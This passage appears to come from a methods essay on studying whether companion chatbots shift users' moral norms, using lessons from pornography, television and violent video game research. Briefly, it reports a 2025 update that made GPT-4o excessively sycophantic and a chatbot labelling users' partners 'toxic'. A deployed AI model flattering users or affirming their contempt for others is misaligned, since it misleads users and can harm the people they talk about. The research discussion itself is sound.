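Pornography research comes closer to the sister's complaint, because some panel studies measured attitudes to women. *Online Pornography Consumption, Risky Behaviors, and Sexist Attitudes in Adolescence* reviews the evidence. In a panel study by Brown and L'Engle, pornography use predicted less progressive views of gender roles among both sexes. Peter and Valkenburg found that it predicted seeing women as sex objects. Other studies found no link with sexism, and in some experiments pornography affected only men who were low in agreeableness or who thought the pornography was realistic.

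Selection could account for part of the positive findings. In Peter and Valkenburg's panel, the link ran both ways among boys, and boys who already saw women as sex objects later watched more pornography. The panel models adjust for each person's earlier attitude, but a single earlier answer is an imperfect measure of someone's usual attitude, which is why the cross-lagged model failed in the worked example. Both panel studies were published in 2009, six years before Hamaker and colleagues published the random-intercept model, so their estimates may include some of the same false effect.

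Results can also differ between panels that use the same method. Kohut and Štulhofer (2018), in *Is pornography use a risk for adolescent well-being?*, analysed two panels of Croatian adolescents, with 455 and 858 participants. Earlier pornography use did not predict a later fall in well-being in either panel. Among girls in one panel, it predicted increases in self-esteem and in symptoms of depression and anxiety. The other panel did not show this, so a researcher with only one of the panels might have drawn a firmer conclusion.

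### Events that change both use and attitudes

The random-intercept model controls for stable differences between people, but not for events during the study. Suppose a companion has no effect, and 100 of 1,000 men go through a breakup in spring. The breakup leads each of them to talk to his companion for an extra half hour a day and, by summer, makes him 5 points more tolerant of contempt for women. The other 900 don't change. The extra half hour would then appear to raise tolerance by 5 points. Lacko and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured influences of this kind could bias their results.

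Researchers can ask about such events. Folk and Dunn asked participants whether they had moved house, broken up with a partner, started a relationship or become a parent. Breakups tended to be followed by lower social connection but not by more chatbot use, so they are unlikely to explain a link between social connection and chatbot use. This check works only for events that researchers think to ask about, and a man who is gradually falling in with misogynist friends may not report any event.

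### Adjusting for too much

If a companion chatbot changes a variable, adjusting for that variable can remove part of the chatbot's effect from the estimate. Researchers call this over-adjustment. Suppose a year of use makes a man 2 points more tolerant of contempt, and 1.5 of those points arise because he sees less of the friends who used to correct him. A study that adjusts for time spent with friends will estimate an effect of only 0.5 points.

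Kohut and Štulhofer tried to avoid over-adjustment by adjusting for impulsiveness and family environment, which pornography use is unlikely to change. Other researchers disagree about which factors to adjust for. Przybylski and Weinstein, in *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour*, found no link in a single survey. *The Question of Violent Video Games and Aggression* (2025) reanalysed their data, found a link, and argues that over-adjustment had helped to hide it. But the reanalysis also used a different measure of exposure to violence, so over-adjustment may explain only part of the gap between the two results.

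Some variables can bias the results whether or not researchers adjust for them. Loneliness might lead a man to use a companion more and also make him more resentful of women, so a study should adjust for it. But if the companion makes him lonelier, adjusting for loneliness removes part of the effect. Researchers can instead weight each man by 1 divided by the probability that he would do what he actually did. Suppose that in a given month 80% of lonely men use a companion, compared with 20% of other men. A lonely user gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, and a lonely non-user gets 1/0.2 = 5. With 100 men of each kind, lonely men then make up half of the weighted users and half of the weighted non-users. Repeating this every month balances loneliness at each step without holding it constant afterwards, but it can't balance anything the researchers didn't measure.

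### Negative-control outcomes

Researchers can look for hidden influences by including an outcome that the companion should not affect. If use appears to change that outcome too, something else is probably responsible. In the invented case, the conversations are about women and never about tax, so a study could ask how wrong it is to cheat on taxes. If heavier use predicted rises of 0.10 standard deviations in tolerance of contempt and 0.09 in tolerance of tax evasion, the companion's talk about women would be a poor explanation for the first result. Perhaps men having a bad year use companions more and become more cynical about everything.

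The control question has to be one that the hidden influence would affect about as much as the main question. A breakup might make a man resent women without changing his views on tax, so unchanged answers about tax wouldn't rule out the breakup as the cause of his resentment. The companion might also make its users more lenient in general, for example by excusing whatever they confess to, and this could change their answers to the control question too. Logged conversations would help because researchers could choose control topics that each user had never raised.

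### How often to survey

The right gap between surveys depends on how long an effect lasts. Suppose a man uses his companion heavily for a few weeks, then returns to his usual amount, and any shift in his attitude shrinks by 2% each day. Only about 9% of the shift would remain after four months and 3% after six, so a study with six-month gaps would almost certainly miss it. If the heavier use continued, the effect could build up and longer gaps would be less of a problem. *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play* made a related prediction, that studies of violent games would find larger effects when the gaps were longer.

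Short gaps have problems too. *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being* used two-week gaps partly because many people play only occasionally, and a one-day gap would miss most of their play. Frequent questions about contempt for women might also make participants think about the subject more, or encourage them to repeat their earlier answers.

A two-week gap can't by itself show normalization, which may take months. Teng and colleagues call for studies lasting months or years. A companion panel could combine the two timescales by surveying people every two weeks for two months, then repeating the series every six months for two years. The fortnightly surveys would show whether attitudes change soon after chatbot use changes, and the later series would show whether people's usual attitudes had shifted. That comes to about 20 surveys, so they would have to be short.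 Folk and Dunn asked for only four, and fewer than half of their participants completed them all.

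## Outages, bans and launches as natural experiments

In a panel study, users decide when to talk to their companions more, and whatever prompts the decision may also change their attitudes. Researchers can avoid this problem when something outside users' control, such as a regulator's order or an app redesign, changes their exposure. Such an event is a natural experiment if it affects some people and not others for reasons unrelated to their attitudes. Researchers don't have to assign anyone a harmful companion, and the event may reach people who would never join a trial. The main difficulty is estimating how those people would have changed without it.

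### Difference-in-differences

Suppose a company updates its companion in March so that it objects when users express contempt for women, while a rival leaves its companion unchanged. Researchers happen to have measured tolerance of contempt among both companies' users in February, on the 100-point scale, and measure it again in August.

| | February | August | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users of the updated companion | 47 | 46 | −1 |
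| Users of the unchanged companion | 43 | 44 | +1 |

In August, users of the updated companion are still 2 points more tolerant than the others, so a single survey would make the update look useless or harmful. Comparing them with themselves in February shows a fall of 1 point. But tolerance rose by a point among the other users, perhaps because of something in the news. Difference-in-differences subtracts the second change from the first:

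estimated effect = (46 − 47) − (44 − 43) = −2 points

The 4-point gap in February does not bias the result, because the subtraction removes any constant difference between the groups. The method therefore suits research on companion chatbots, whose users differ from other people to begin with. The textbook chapter *Difference-in-differences* describes a steady rise in the method's use in economics since the early 1980s.

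The estimate depends on the parallel trends assumption, here that the first group would also have risen by 1 point without the update, from 47 to 48. Nobody can check this directly. If that group had already been losing a point of tolerance every six months, it would have reached 46 anyway and the update had no effect. Researchers therefore check whether the groups moved together in earlier surveys. They also run placebo tests, which repeat the calculation for a date when nothing happened and should show no effect. As in a trial, they have to count people in their original group, including those who leave the updated companion for its rival.

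### Cable television and wife-beating in India

Television has given researchers several natural experiments, one of which measured a moral attitude. *The Power of TV* (Jensen and Oster, 2009) used a survey that followed households in 180 Indian villages for three years. Cable television reached 21 of the villages during the survey, while 91 already had it and 68 never got it. Women said whether a husband may beat his wife in each of six situations, such as when she neglects the children or cooks badly. After cable arrived, the average number of situations in which they accepted a beating fell by 0.16, so exposure to television had apparently made the norm against wife-beating stricter.

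Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, reproduced most of the results from the original data and code, but interpreted them differently. When they counted only women who rejected beating in every situation, cable had no effect. It also had almost no effect on women with no education, who made up 54% of the sample.

They also found that one question didn't match its description. Jensen and Oster had said it asked whether a man may beat his wife if her family doesn't provide the expected money or jewellery. About 80% of women in the state of Tamil Nadu seemed to agree, compared with 3% in a national survey. But the interviewers had asked about a wife who misuses household money, because an alleged dowry murder was in the news. Without this question, the effect shrinks by a third and is only marginally significant.

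In Development Impact's *How scientific are scientific replications?*, the World Bank economist Berk Özler defended the original study against an earlier version of the replication. He objected that dropping the question with the strongest result looked like data mining, and that the replicators had run 54 subgroup tests, of which two or three would be significant by chance. He also quoted Jensen and Oster's reply that only one of 18 ways of building the index made the result non-significant.

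The average effect seems fairly robust to how researchers build the index. But the data support only the claim that respondents accepted fewer excuses for beating, not that more of them rejected it altogether. A chatbot study could run into the same dispute unless researchers chose its main measure in advance.

The more serious weakness is that the result depends on 21 villages. If some of them got a new road or a women's group in the same year as cable, the estimate of television's effect would include the effect of the road or group. For this reason, Iversen and Palmer-Jones find it suspicious that attitudes shifted as early as the year cable arrived. The survey also didn't record which programmes people watched, so it couldn't show which content mattered.

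### Soap operas and births in Brazil

The television network Globo spread across Brazil gradually, which gave researchers far more places to compare. It dominated soap opera production, and the heroines of these soaps had unusually small families. In *Soap Operas and Fertility* (2012), La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea found that women had fewer children once their area received the signal. In the 2008 version of the paper, Globo reached 4 of 3,659 areas in 1970 and 3,147 in 1991. Its arrival lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by about 0.6 percentage points, from an average of about 9%, an effect similar to that of two more years of schooling for the woman.

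Globo reached the most developed areas first, and birth rates might have been falling faster there anyway. La Ferrara and colleagues tested this and found that births did not start to fall before the signal arrived, and that neither future coverage nor coverage in neighbouring areas predicted current births. The government had also handed out broadcasting licences as political favours, which makes it less likely that the timing of Globo's arrival followed trends in family size.

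They also had evidence on whether the content mattered. Parents in areas with Globo were more likely to name children after characters in that year's soap operas, so some of them were clearly paying attention. A rival network that showed imported programmes had no significant effect on births.

This is the strongest of the television studies, but it measured conduct using census data, which didn't cover attitudes. It therefore can't show whether women came to see small families as more acceptable or simply wanted the life they saw on screen. For a similar study of companion chatbots, researchers would need to know what the chatbots had said, as well as where and when people could use them.

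### "16 and Pregnant" and trends that may not be parallel

MTV's reality show *16 and Pregnant* reached the whole United States at once in June 2009, so there was no unexposed area to use for comparison. Kearney and Levine compared television markets where young people had watched a lot of MTV before the show with markets where they had watched less. In 2015 they concluded that the show had reduced teenage births by 4.3% in the year and a half after it began.

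David Jaeger, Ted Joyce and Robert Kaestner then added data from earlier years. According to *Reality TV check* from IZA, the institute that published their critique, teenage births had already been falling faster in the markets that watched more MTV. They still found significant "effects" when they pretended the show had started in 2005, 2006 or 2007. The recession was another possible cause, since it may have hit some markets harder than others at about the same time.

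Kearney and Levine (2016), in *Does Reality TV Induce Real Effects?*, accepted that trends had diverged in the mid-2000s but saw no sign of this in their own data, which began in 2005. They also pointed to a sudden drop when the show began. Their own placebo test, using a false start date in early 2008, gave a non-significant estimate of −1.3, compared with −3.6 for the real date.

The placebo test can't rule out an earlier divergence as large as the supposed effect of the show. Its estimate has a standard error of 1.7, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about −4.6 to 2.0.

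Jaeger and colleagues also let each market follow its own curved trend. The table shows how this changed the estimated effect of the show's ratings on birth rates.

| Years of data | Original model | With a separate trend for each market |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2010 | −2.4 | −1.6 |
| 2003–2011 | −3.1 | −1.7 |
| 2001–2012 | −3.7 | −0.8 (not significant) |
| 1999–2013 | −3.6 | −1.4 |

Kearney and Levine stress that three of the four estimates with separate trends remain significant. But each is at least a third smaller than the original, and one is four fifths smaller. The show may have reduced births somewhat, but the data don't support a figure as precise as 4.3%. Companies often update a chatbot for all users at once, and anyone who compares its heavy and light users will face the same problem.

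### What chatbot events could show

A useful event would change some people's exposure to chatbots, at a time unrelated to their attitudes, after researchers had measured their moral norms. The events so far differ in how well they meet the first two conditions.

| Event | Whose exposure changed | Was the timing unrelated to attitudes? |
|---|---|---|
| Replika removes erotic role-play, February 2023 | Replika users, including adults outside Italy | Largely, since an Italian regulator's concern about minors prompted it |
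| OpenAI replaces GPT-4o with GPT-5, August 2025 | ChatGPT users everywhere | Largely, though OpenAI announced it in advance |
| Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors, late 2025 | Users under 18 | Doubtful, since it followed lawsuits and public alarm |
| Service outages | Everyone using the service at the time | Usually |
| School bans in New York and Los Angeles, September 2026 | Pupils, mainly during school hours | Doubtful, since districts chose to act |

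No one appears to have measured users' moral norms before any of these events. The best study so far is about grief. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes how Julian De Freitas and colleagues analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after the Replika and GPT-5 updates. Negative posts rose from 13% to 38% of the total on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Some users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else".

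These figures compare each forum only with its own past, so a similar forum for an unaffected chatbot would be a useful comparison. They also measure posts rather than people. Suppose a forum has 1,000 posts a month, of which 130 are negative. If unhappy users post four times as often after an update and everyone else posts as before, the negative share will rise from 13% to about 37% even though nobody's mood has changed. De Freitas also cautions that Reddit users are self-selected and more likely to be heavy users. A study that looked for contemptuous language in the same posts would have the same problems.

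The Replika update removed sexual content, so it could help test whether erotic role-play affects attitudes to women. Researchers could have compared Replika users with users of a companion app that still allowed sexual content. But some users experienced the update as a rejection, and rejection alone might make a man more resentful.

GPT-5 is more relevant to the invented case because it was reportedly colder and less sycophantic than its predecessor. If affirmation makes contempt worse, ChatGPT users should have become less contemptuous than users of other chatbots in the months after the launch. However, OpenAI soon restored the older model for paying users after complaints. Users who returned to it had chosen the more affirming model, so researchers would have to keep them in the ChatGPT group.

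An OpenAI update in April 2025 accidentally made GPT-4o much more sycophantic. It is one of the few events that increased the kind of exposure critics fear, but the company withdrew it within days.

### A comparison at the age of 18

Character.AI's restriction suggests a neater comparison, because it applied to 17-year-olds but not to 18-year-olds. The two groups are similar in most ways and saw the same news about chatbots. If researchers had surveyed both groups before and after the restriction, comparing how their answers changed would have given fairly convincing evidence. Some minors will have lied about their age, though, and others will have moved to a different chatbot.

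Researchers would also need to survey Character.AI users specifically. Suppose they surveyed 17-year-olds in general, 10% of whom had used Character.AI, and half of those users switched to another chatbot. If losing the companion reduced tolerance of contempt by 2 points among the users who didn't switch, the average for all 17-year-olds would fall by only 0.1 points, or d = 0.005. By the basic formula for a trial, detecting that would require more than 600,000 people per group.

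### Why a short outage reveals attachment but not norms

Of the three, outages have the closest to random timing, and users can't avoid them. They are well suited to studying attachment, which is easiest to see when the companion is missing. If the man in the invented case feels anxious after three hours without the companion, researchers can learn this the same day.

A norm, by contrast, is supposed to persist when the companion is absent, so outages have the same weakness as paid breaks from chatbots, but to a greater degree. If 98% of a shift in norms survives each day, a 12-hour outage removes only about 1% of it. With a full effect of d = 0.2, users with and without access would differ by 0.002 standard deviations, and researchers would need nearly 4 million people in each group to detect this. Any difference they did find on the day could simply be due to frustrated people giving harsher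 answers.

Launches are more useful than outages because people start without the exposure, as they did in the Indian and Brazilian studies. Many people have already used chatbots, but companies still release new features in some countries before others. Researchers could compare countries that get a voice mode or a longer memory early with countries that get the same feature late, since either could change what a companion is like to talk to. Laws on companions that take effect on different dates could provide similar comparisons.

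### School bans that end at the school gate

In September 2026, as Education Week reported, New York City's school district banned student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. These policies cover large districts and have clear start dates, but they mostly affect schoolwork. Pupils can still talk to companion chatbots all evening, and those who lose a chatbot at school might use one more at home. Finding no change in pupils' moral norms would therefore provide very little evidence about the effects of companion chatbots.

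New York's ban offers a comparison between grades, since eighth-graders are usually in middle school and ninth-graders in high school. The two grades may follow different trends because ninth-graders have just changed schools. To account for this, researchers could measure how the gap between the grades changes in New York and subtract the change in the same gap in a city without a ban. Using the gap would also remove anything that affected both grades equally across New York.

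The result would still depend on one city. If a bullying scandal led its middle schools to teach respect more firmly that autumn, surveying another 10,000 pupils there would not separate the effect of that teaching from the effect of the ban. Studying more districts would help, especially if they adopted bans in different years. Researchers would also have to ask about home use, because the ban is a useful test only if it changes pupils' total chatbot use.

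### Tracking moral language

When nobody surveyed people beforehand, old recordings may still show how they talked. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues reported in 2024 that words ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve", became more common in academic talks on YouTube after its release. Some speakers may have been reading scripts written by ChatGPT, so unscripted conversation would be better evidence that people have picked up its vocabulary.

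Researchers could use the same method for moral language. Sharma and colleagues found Claude calling users' partners "toxic" and "narcissistic", for example. Suppose chatbots call people "toxic" much more often than humans do, but call them "cruel" about as often as humans do. If "toxic" rises from 40 to 60 uses per million words of speech after a chatbot's release, while "cruel" rises from 40 to 45, the difference-in-differences estimate of the chatbot's effect is 15 extra uses of "toxic" per million words.

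The parallel trends assumption now applies to words. If "toxic" had already been spreading for years through social media and self-help books, the calculation would attribute that spread to the chatbot too. Researchers should therefore choose the words from chatbot transcripts before looking at human speech, match them with words that had followed similar trends, and run placebo tests on earlier dates.

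Kearney and Levine linked the MTV show to tweets and searches about birth control. In *Tweet Sixteen and Pregnant*, Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner found that the link was negative or not significant once they included periods without new episodes. The results also depended on whether they weighted the data by the total number of tweets, which was growing exponentially. A study of moral language would need similar checks, because what people record and publish also changes over time.

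Even a real rise in the use of a word would be hard to interpret. Someone who calls an ex-girlfriend "toxic" may be condemning cruelty or expressing contempt. Tolerance is even harder to count, because it often consists of not objecting. Researchers could have people read undated exchanges in which someone makes a contemptuous remark and record whether anyone objects. That would measure something closer to a norm than word counts do, though only among people who let others hear their conversations.

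### Effects on people who don't use chatbots

Users also pass language on to other people, and they might pass on norms too. If the man in the invented case starts belittling women in front of his friends, the friends may come to think this is acceptable even if they never open the app.

The Indian data suggest that exposure can spread beyond households with a television. In villages with cable, 38% of women with no education and no television at home watched at least once a week, compared with 7% in villages without cable. Iversen and Palmer-Jones also found that women in households without a television gained some autonomy after cable arrived. They may have watched at a neighbour's house or learned from people who had watched, but the survey can't show which.

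Users' influence on non-users undermines comparisons between the two groups. Suppose a companion chatbot makes its users 2 points more tolerant of contempt, and their influence makes everyone else 0.5 points more tolerant. Difference-in-differences would show an effect of only 1.5 points. If a quarter of the population uses the companion, the average shift is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.875 points, and non-users account for more than 40% of it. If the users' behaviour instead made other people 0.5 points stricter, the method would overstate the effect on users as 2.5 points.

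Comparing whole communities avoids much of this problem if people mix mainly within them. Researchers could offer free subscriptions to a large share of the people in some towns and a small share in others, chosen at random, and survey only those who received no offer. If those people's norms shifted more in the towns with many offers, the companion had influenced people who weren't offered it. The survey should cover perceived norms as well as personal attitudes, since Rwanda's radio drama mainly changed perceived norms.

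## Publication bias and the dispute over pooled results

One study is unlikely to settle whether companion chatbots shift moral norms, so reviewers will eventually pool many studies in a meta-analysis, which is a weighted average of their results. The usual weight for each study is:

weight = 1 / (SE² + τ²)

SE is the study's standard error, and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across studies. Precise studies therefore count for more. A fixed-effect analysis assumes that τ is zero, while a random-effects analysis estimates it.

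Publication bias means that studies with positive results are more likely to be published. A pooled average is misleading if the studies available to those reviewing the literature differ from the full set that researchers ran. Research on violent video games shows how hard it is to correct for this bias afterwards.

### How a small effect becomes a large one

Suppose a companion chatbot raises tolerance of contempt by d = 0.1, and many teams test this with 50 people per group. Each team's estimate has a standard error of √(2/50) = 0.2, so the estimates scatter widely around 0.1. To be significant, an estimate must reach 1.96 × 0.2 = 0.39, about four times the true effect. If only significant positive results appear, about 7 studies in 100 get published, and all of them exaggerate. Their average is:

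published average = d + SE × φ(z) / [1 − Φ(z)], where z = 1.96 − d/SE

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of the area under the curve to the left of z. With z = 1.46, the average is 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.137/0.072 = 0.48.

If the chatbot had no effect, the published average would be 0.47, and if the true effect were 0.2, it would be 0.50. A reader who sees only the published studies can therefore barely tell which of the three effects is the true one. Larger studies reduce the problem, as the table shows for a true effect of 0.1.

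| People per group | Share of studies published | Average published d |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7% | 0.48 |
| 200 | 17% | 0.25 |
| 500 | 35% | 0.17 |
| 2,000 | 89% | 0.11 |

Real journals are less strict than this. If they also published one in five of the other results, the average for studies with 50 people per group would fall to 0.19, still nearly double the true effect.

### Detecting and correcting the bias

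A funnel plot shows each study's effect against its standard error. Without bias, small studies should scatter widely and evenly on both sides of the large ones, forming a funnel. A gap where small null studies should be suggests that some went unpublished. But the funnel is also lopsided if small studies really have larger effects, perhaps because a small team can give each participant a more intensive treatment. With only a few studies, nobody can judge the shape reliably.

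Trim-and-fill is meant to restore the missing side. It removes the most extreme studies from the fuller side until the rest look symmetrical and finds the centre of what remains. Then it puts the removed studies back, along with a mirror image of each. This assumes that the missing studies are those with the most extreme results in one direction, whereas journals are more likely to reject results for being non-significant. In the example with 50 people per group, every published estimate is above 0.39, so the centre of any subset is too, and trim-and-fill can't produce an estimate close to 0.1.

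PET-PEESE fits a line through the funnel and reads off the effect that a study with no sampling error would find, b₀:

PET: d = b₀ + b₁ × SE + error

PEESE: d = b₀ + b₁ × SE² + error

If the true effect is zero and only significant positive results are published, the published average is always 2.34 standard errors, so PET's straight line gives an estimate of exactly zero. If there is a real effect, large studies nearly always detect it and are hardly biased, so the relationship between published effect and standard error curves, and PEESE fits better. Researchers usually start with PET and switch to PEESE if PET finds a significant effect. Fitted to the four averages in the table, with more weight on the larger studies, PET gives 0.04 and PEESE gives 0.10. Choosing between them requires many studies of varied sizes, and both methods overcorrect if the effects in small studies really are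 larger.

Selection models describe the filter itself. For each published study, they calculate:

likelihood = chance of publication at that p-value × probability of that result / average chance of publication for a study of that size

The software then looks for the average effect, the spread of true effects and the publication chances that make the published results most likely. Unlike the simpler methods, this allows true effects to vary. It needs some non-significant studies, because without them the researcher has to guess the publication chances. It can also go wrong if researchers tried several ways of scoring the results until one was significant, as the noise-blast task allows, because the bias then arises before they submit the paper.

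### Violent games, 2010 to 2020

Anderson and colleagues published the best-known meta-analysis of violent video games in 2010. They linked the games to aggressive thoughts, feelings and behaviour in experiments, surveys and longitudinal studies. In short experiments, the effect on aggressive behaviour was r = 0.21, or about d = 0.43. They reported little evidence of publication bias and said that effects were larger in better experiments.

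Five years later, Christopher Ferguson pooled 101 studies of children and adolescents in *Do Angry Birds Make for Angry Children?* and found a correlation of 0.06 between video games and aggression. The correlations with poorer social behaviour, depression and attention problems were even smaller, and Ferguson considered all of them minimal.

Hannah Rothstein and Brad Bushman called the analysis "fatally flawed" in *Methodological and Reporting Errors in Meta-Analytic Reviews Make Other Meta-Analysts Angry* (2015). Only one person had coded the studies, so nobody could check the coding for consistency. Their main statistical complaint was that Ferguson had pooled partial correlations, which adjust for other variables, even though the adjustments differed from study to study.

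An example with invented numbers shows how much this choice can matter. Suppose aggression and violent gaming correlate at 0.15. Boys play more violent games (r = 0.4) and are more aggressive (r = 0.25). The correlation after adjusting for sex is:

(0.15 − 0.4 × 0.25) / √[(1 − 0.4²)(1 − 0.25²)] = 0.056

Both figures are correct. The first measures how much more aggressive people who play violent games are, and the second is closer to an estimate of the games' effect. But if one study adjusts for sex and another also adjusts for friendships that gaming may have changed, the average of their results has no clear meaning.

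Luis Furuya-Kanamori and Suhail Doi reanalysed Ferguson's data in *Angry Birds, Angry Children, and Angry Meta-Analysts*. They argued that researchers can pool partial correlations if the adjustments are similar enough. Using a different statistical model, they found a pooled estimate of 0.055 for violent games, with an interval from 0.019 to 0.091. The objections to Ferguson's method were reasonable, but this reanalysis suggests that the issues they raised made little difference to the result. Ferguson (2015) also presented data in his reply to the critics, *Pay No Attention to That Data Behind the Curtain*, to show that the adjusted figures had not distorted the result.

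Two other responses accepted that there was something to explain. *Video Games Do Indeed Influence Children and Adolescents’ Aggression, Prosocial Behavior* (2015) argued that Ferguson's own numbers were evidence of harm. Patti Valkenburg, in *The Limited Informativeness of Meta-Analyses of Media Effects* (2015), rejected the partial correlations but also complained that two camps were arguing over an average when children react very differently to the same content. Pooled averages would also hide such differences among users of companion chatbots unless the original studies report results for different kinds of user.

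In 2017, Joseph Hilgard, Christopher Engelhardt and Jeffrey Rouder reanalysed the 2010 pool and found considerable bias in some sets of experiments. Larger experiments tended to show smaller effects, and an unusual number of results fell just below p = 0.05. The filter for "best practices" had removed nearly all the non-significant experiments, which could also explain why the better experiments seemed to show larger effects. Trim-and-fill lowered the effect on behaviour only from 0.21 to 0.18. P-curve, which estimates the effect from how far the significant p-values fall below 0.05, gave 0.08. Overall, Hilgard and colleagues put the effect between 0.02 and 0.15.

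An experiment needs about 140 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of r = 0.21 with a one-tailed test, but 960 to detect r = 0.08. Four in five of the "best practices" experiments had fewer than 140 participants. Hilgard and colleagues did not dispute the surveys or the longitudinal studies.

In *Violent Video Game Effects Remain a Societal Concern*, Kepes, Bushman and Anderson conceded that selective publication had damaged knowledge of the subject, but concluded that it had probably exaggerated the effects only modestly. They removed outliers, applied trim-and-fill, averaged the five most precise studies and used a selection model with publication chances set in advance. Hilgard considered several of these methods too weak to remove all the bias, and the worked example supports him on trim-and-fill. But the range from 0.02 to 0.15 shows that the stronger methods could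 establish little. Hilgard and colleagues later ran their own experiment, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Study Finds No Evidence That More Violent, Difficult Video Games Spur Aggression* reports that neither the violence nor the difficulty of the game affected aggressive behaviour.

The dispute then moved to longitudinal studies. *Metaanalysis of the Relationship Between Violent Video Game Play and Physical Aggression* (Prescott, Sargent and Hull, 2018) pooled 24 of them, with over 17,000 participants and three months to four years between measurements. After adjusting for earlier aggression, playing violent games predicted later physical aggression with an effect size of 0.106 in the random-effects analysis, or 0.078 with every available adjustment. It found no evidence of publication bias. Ferguson told Scientific American that such an effect was practically meaningless,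 since it would explain less than 1% of the variation in aggression (0.078² = 0.6%).

Aaron Drummond, James Sauer and Ferguson preregistered their own meta-analysis, *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play*, which covered 28 samples and about 21,000 young people. They criticised Prescott and colleagues for missing some studies and for using some figures that were higher than those in the original papers. Their own pooled estimate was 0.059. They found no sign of publication bias either, which is plausible for samples averaging about 750 people. Eleven of the 28 results (39%) were significant, close to the 33% expected from the studies' estimated power.

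They had also expected effects to be larger with longer gaps between surveys if exposure accumulates. Effects were slightly smaller instead, though the length of the gap made little difference. Comparing gaps is also an imperfect test of accumulation, because a longer gap gives an effect more time to fade and doesn't necessarily mean more play.

### The American Psychological Association's statements

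While researchers argued, a task force of the American Psychological Association (APA) published its own report in August 2015. It had pooled 31 studies, according to the Comic Book Legal Defense Fund (CBLDF), a group that defends comics against censorship. The task force linked violent games to more aggressive behaviour, thoughts and feelings, more desensitisation and less empathy. It called the games a risk factor, but found too few studies to draw conclusions about crime. Kleinman (2015) reported for the BBC, in *Do video games make people violent?*, that more than 200 academics had signed an open letter criticising the research.

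In March 2020, the APA revised its resolution to say that the evidence did not support a causal link between violent games and violent behaviour. It still affirmed a "small, reliable association" with aggression "such as yelling and pushing", according to Stevivor's *No link between violent behaviour and games, psychologists say*. The two statements are compatible, because pushing someone is aggressive but is not what people usually mean by violence, though many readers took the revision as a reversal. McAloon (2020) reported in *APA: Video games' link to aggression doesn't tie games to violent behavior* that the APA wanted to stop politicians and the media from misstating the earlier findings. NYU Stern's *Why We Need to Return to the Question of the Effects* (2024) accepts that a careful reader would find the 2020 wording reasonable, but includes the statement among authoritative-sounding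 pronouncements that can muddle public understanding.

The same year, *Reexamining the Findings of the American Psychological Association's 2015 Task Force* tried to reproduce the 2015 pool. This was difficult because some of the included studies did not seem to contain relevant data, and the task force had left out many others that were available. The new analysis found negligible links with aggressive behaviour, small ones with aggressive thoughts and feelings, and stronger ones with desensitisation. Ferguson, a co-author, said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Violent Video Games and Aggression* that the evidence was insufficient for the task force's conclusions.

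Desensitisation is the most interesting of these outcomes for normalization, though the argument over aggression has drawn attention away from it. Someone who reacts less strongly to violence may be on the way to finding it acceptable. But a weaker reaction is not a moral judgement, since a surgeon can get used to blood without becoming more accepting of violence. The reanalysis also found signs that weak methods and researchers' expectations had raised the effect sizes, particularly in experiments.

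### Do the rival pools agree?

In 2019, Maya Mathur and Tyler VanderWeele argued that the rival meta-analyses conflicted less than everyone thought. Reviewers usually report an average and whether it differs significantly from zero. Mathur and VanderWeele instead estimated what share of the true effects exceeded a given size. If true effects follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation τ, the share above a threshold q is:

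share above q = 1 − Φ((q − μ)/τ)

Suppose one pool has an average correlation of 0.14 and another has 0.06, both with τ = 0.05. Over 99% of true effects are above zero in the first pool, and 88% are in the second. Both pools therefore suggest small effects, mostly towards more aggression. But 79% of the effects in the first pool exceed 0.10, compared with 21% in the second, so the effects differ much more in size than in direction between the pools.

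Mathur and VanderWeele's selection model lowered the average effect in the 2010 pool, across all study types, to 0.14. They estimated that all the true effects were above zero, 76% were above 0.10 and 10% were above 0.20. Ferguson objected that the true effects couldn't all be above zero because some of the studies had reported negative ones. This objection confuses true effects with estimates. If the true correlation is 0.08, about a fifth of studies with 100 participants will find a negative correlation by chance.

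Drummond and Sauer objected more strongly in *Divergent meta-analyses do not present uniform evidence*, arguing that the pools are not equally rigorous, so agreement between a good one and a bad one means little. After Hilgard's corrections, the 2010 experiments agreed closely with Ferguson's pool, and the shared effect was tiny. Drummond and Sauer also pointed out that meta-analyses of extrasensory perception find significant effects of similar size, so they dismissed the game effects as practically meaningless.

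Mathur answered that their case rested on corrected averages and ignored how much true effects vary. She also doubted that laboratory experiments are the best evidence, because letting people put hot sauce in a stranger's food after half an hour of gaming may reveal less about real aggression than a careful study of people who have been violent. Small effects can matter when millions of people are exposed. And extrasensory perception is far less plausible to begin with than an effect of violent games.

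Her last reply is right about whether games have an effect, but it doesn't make the pooled figure a reliable estimate of the effect's size. If ordinary research practices can produce a correlation this large for something that almost certainly doesn't exist, they can produce one for violent games too. Mathur accepted that small effects are more vulnerable to bias and said the reanalysis was not meant to resolve the methodological problems.

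### What the two sides disagreed about

| Pool | Evidence | Pooled correlation with aggression |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues, 2010 | Short experiments | 0.21 |
| Hilgard and colleagues, 2017 | The same experiments, corrected for bias | 0.02 to 0.15 |
| Ferguson, 2015 | Studies of children and adolescents | 0.06 |
| Prescott and colleagues, 2018 | 24 longitudinal studies | 0.08 |
| Drummond and colleagues, 2020 | 28 longitudinal samples | 0.06 |

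The disagreement about data mattered for short experiments, where the missing studies could account for most of the effect or relatively little of it. It was minor for longitudinal studies, where the confidence intervals of the two estimates (0.053 to 0.102 and 0.034 to 0.084) overlap substantially despite the complaints about individual figures.

The two sides disagreed more about study quality. In the 2020 pool, the average correlation was 0.026 in samples with a standardised measure of aggression and 0.113 in the rest. In the ten samples that followed at least three of six recommended practices, the average was 0.012, which was not significantly different from zero. The average correlation was 0.114 in papers that cited no research against their own hypothesis and 0.032 in the others.

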